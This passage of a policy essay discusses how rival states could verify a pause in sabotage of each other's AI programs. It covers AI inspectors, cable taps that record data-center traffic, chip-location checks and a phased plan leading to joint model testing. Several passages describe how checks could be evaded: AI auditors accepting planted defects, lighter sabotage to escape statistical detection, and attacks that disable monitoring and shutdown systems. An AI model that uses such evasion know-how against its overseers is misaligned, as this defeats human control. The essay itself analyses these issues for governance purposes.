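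Neutrality is hard to preserve, however. The body needs experts and equipment, and many of the best come from the two rivals. It also can't control how either government uses its findings. If the coercing state attacked a site soon after the body visited it, the target would probably refuse the body further access too.

### How the target could show safe conduct

The target has to prove what it is doing without revealing its model weights, its methods or the weak points of its data centers. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using AI inspectors, an idea they called speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI would examine code and commands inside the facility and report only whether the site was building a new destabilizing model. The two sides could then erase the AI so that it couldn't pass on what it had seen, as a human inspector might.

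*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a version of this in which the AI auditor runs in a sealed part of a processor, reads the secret files and answers the other side's true-or-false questions. It signs its answers with a cryptographic key, and the files stay private. The target would have to limit the number of questions, since twenty true-or-false answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

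AI inspectors can also accept flawed evidence. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on evidence files from computer networks. The researchers planted one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each of 24 files. Both models accepted all 24. A simple program with fixed rules rejected all of them, though the researchers had written its rules for exactly those defects. Stronger models may do better, but here they would be inspecting evidence from a government trying to deceive them.

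Other methods depend less on an AI's judgment. With privacy-preserving computation, as Lawfare explains it, one country runs an agreed program on its own secret data. The other sees only the result but can confirm that the right program ran on the right data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using such techniques to check what a developer declares about its computing, either with fixed tests or with more flexible testing by AI agents or people. It warns that human testers would make secrets harder to protect.

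*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the cables in a data center and record what the chips are doing. The owner keeps the records but first commits to them with digital fingerprints, so that it can't rewrite them later. Inspectors then choose records at random and rerun the work on trusted computers. If 1 percent of the records conceal forbidden training, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the taps capture all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for such a device, intended for rivals who don't trust each other's chips.

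Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometers away. The paper proposes this method for enforcing export controls and suggests that experience with it could later help with international agreements. A target might see a tool developed to enforce export controls as part of the pressure against it.

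### What inspectors could do in 2026

Ordinary physical inspection is the most mature option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. The review also quotes Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level of assurance "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level would combine short-notice visits, hardware checks and constant monitoring for deception.

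In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated that states could check AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special hardware and a shared data center that both sides had inspected. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. A state making an offer now could therefore rely on visits and satellite images, but not yet on trusted records of what the chips had done.

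Rodriguez and Cox give a more hopeful estimate in their summary of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a verified US–China deal. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. But those figures apply when developers have little reason to hide. After an attack, the target would have a strong reason to scatter its chips and bury its data centers, as the UAE reportedly considered doing, and inspectors could then miss more of them.

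### How the coercing state could show that sabotage has stopped

The coercing state can't open its intelligence agencies to inspection, so the target has to rely mostly on what it can detect in its own systems. Taps that record all network traffic entering a data center would help it search for intruders as well as show others how it has behaved. But they would not reveal a bribed employee or a chip with a flaw built in at the factory.

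The target could also agree to judge the pause over several months. In the earlier example, one unexplained fault in the first month raised the target's suspicion of continued sabotage to 75 percent. If it waits six months and sees only one fault, its suspicion falls to about 9 percent. If the attacks have stopped, there is about a two in three chance of no more than one fault in that time.

A careful saboteur could defeat this test by sabotaging less. If it raised the monthly chance of a fault from 20 percent to 30 percent instead of 60, the target would need about thirteen times as long to gather equally strong evidence. Lighter sabotage would also delay the project much less, so the test still limits the damage.

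After a fault, the target could ask the coercing state whether it was responsible. A denial would prove little, but an offer to help a neutral laboratory examine the failed equipment would be more believable, because a guilty state would risk exposure. The target might still refuse the offer, because the laboratory's report could show its rival how the equipment works.

### Sparing safety teams and monitoring systems

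Even a state that won't give up sabotage could promise not to harm the people and systems that keep the target's AI under control. These include testing staff, monitoring software, emergency shutdown equipment and the teams that respond to accidents.

The coercing state has a selfish reason to keep this promise. In the launch model used earlier, halving the speed of the target's safety work raises the accident risk the target accepts from 20 to 33 percent. An attack that disabled the monitoring but left the model running could be worse.

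In a comparable agreement, India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January, and the exchanges have continued through several armed clashes.

AI safety work is harder to put on a list of protected targets because the same engineers may both test and improve a model, and safety tests run on the same chips as training. A target could also label its best team a safety team to protect it. The two sides could limit this by capping the protected share of computing power, but the list would still give an attacker names and locations. A promise that covers functions, such as never disabling a shutdown system, reveals less but is harder to check, because covert interference with test results would break it without leaving visible damage.

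### From a first pause to joint testing

The sequence below combines these designs, with illustrative timing. It assumes that cable taps work well enough for both sides to accept them, which was not yet true in 2026.

| When | Coercing state | Target | How either could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Stops all attacks for 60 days and answers for its allies | Pauses training of its most capable system on the same day | Both could continue in secret |
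| Week 2 | Sends warnings of known faults, without conditions | Owes nothing in return | The target could use the information to speed up |
| Week 6 | Reveals one way into the target's network | Gives a neutral body fingerprints of its computing records | The coercing state could reveal a route it no longer needs; the target could leave out a site |
| Month 2 | Extends the pause by six months and promises to spare safety systems | Lets neutral inspectors install taps at one data center | The coercing state could use their findings to choose targets; the target could move risky work elsewhere |
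| Month 5 | Accepts the same taps at one of its own data centers | Resumes training within agreed limits | Both could exceed the limits at other sites |
| Month 8 | Submits a released model for joint testing at a neutral site | Does the same | Both could hold back the weaknesses they find |
| Month 12 | Submits an unreleased model | Does the same | Both could submit a weaker model than their best |

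The target can most easily exploit the deal in the first two months, after the attacks have stopped and before anyone can see inside its data centers. The coercing state can limit the loss by keeping the first pause in attacks short and monitoring electricity use from outside. The coercing state can most easily exploit the deal soon after the inspectors arrive, when it may know more about the target's equipment than ever before. The target can protect itself by admitting the inspectors to a site whose location and purpose the coercing state already knows.

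By month 5 both countries have taps in place, so a country that misuses data from the other's site risks having its own data misused. Testing an unreleased model is the largest step, and the one where a side that has been waiting to cheat is most likely to do so, so the two sides might stop at month 8. Joint tests of released models would still find faults, as the tests between OpenAI and Anthropic did.

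### Cooperation as cover for spying

UN weapons inspections in Iraq during the 1990s show why a target might refuse all this. The inspectors were looking for banned weapons that Saddam Hussein's security services were hiding. In December 1998, the inspectors left Iraq just before four days of American and British bombing, and some of the bombs hit the security services' buildings. Press reports the next month said that American intelligence had used the inspectors' work to listen to those services' communications. American officials said the eavesdropping had served the search for weapons. That may be true, but the same services also protected Saddam, so the information was useful against him too. Iraq didn't admit UN weapons inspectors again until late 2002.

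Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the former American diplomat who hoped AI talks would expose China's vulnerabilities, also called the talks a matter of "self-preservation". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that some Americans want the talks for both reasons.

One way to make an offer believable is to design checks that reveal very little. A true-or-false result about a training run is much less useful to someone planning a strike than an inspector's detailed notes. The target can also insist on equal access to its rival's sites. Neither measure removes the risk, and some checks can't work without intrusion. In 1963, according to War on the Rocks, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits that also allowed spying. The two sides couldn't agree on how many visits to allow, and they left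 underground tests out of the treaty. An AI agreement might have to leave out secret military projects for the same reason.

### Rewards that encourage racing

If a state gets help because it built something dangerous, other states may do the same. Critics raised this objection to the 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two nuclear reactors. A country with a modest AI program might start a reckless project, or exaggerate one, to attract an offer.

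An offer of safety help gives little reason to start racing, because the help has little value to anyone who isn't already building advanced AI. The coercing state can reduce that incentive further by offering the same help to every developer that accepts the conditions, including those that never raced, so that recklessness brings no extra reward. The objection is stronger against offers of chips, money or advanced algorithms, which any state would want. Safety help can still encourage a target that is already racing to go faster, as in the launch model.

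### Helping a rival under attack

A leader who has told voters that a rival's AI threatens the nation will struggle to explain why government experts are now helping to make it work properly. The rival's leaders have a similar problem if they accept help from a country that has killed their citizens or destroyed their equipment.

*Plan A*, which Semafor reported in July 2026 as a call for the United States and China to pause frontier AI research temporarily, has faced this objection even though it involves no sabotage. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

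Limited safety help is easier to defend, because a leader can present it as protection for people at home. Kennedy's officials used a public speech to hint to the Soviet Union about nuclear locks. An offer can also be made secretly, as with the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, but the target can't publicly hold its rival to a secret promise. Delivering the help through a scientific body lets both governments keep some distance from it.

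These answers work best after covert sabotage that neither side has admitted. Once an open attack has killed people, the leaders may be able to do little more than let their scientists publish and keep a channel open for warnings.
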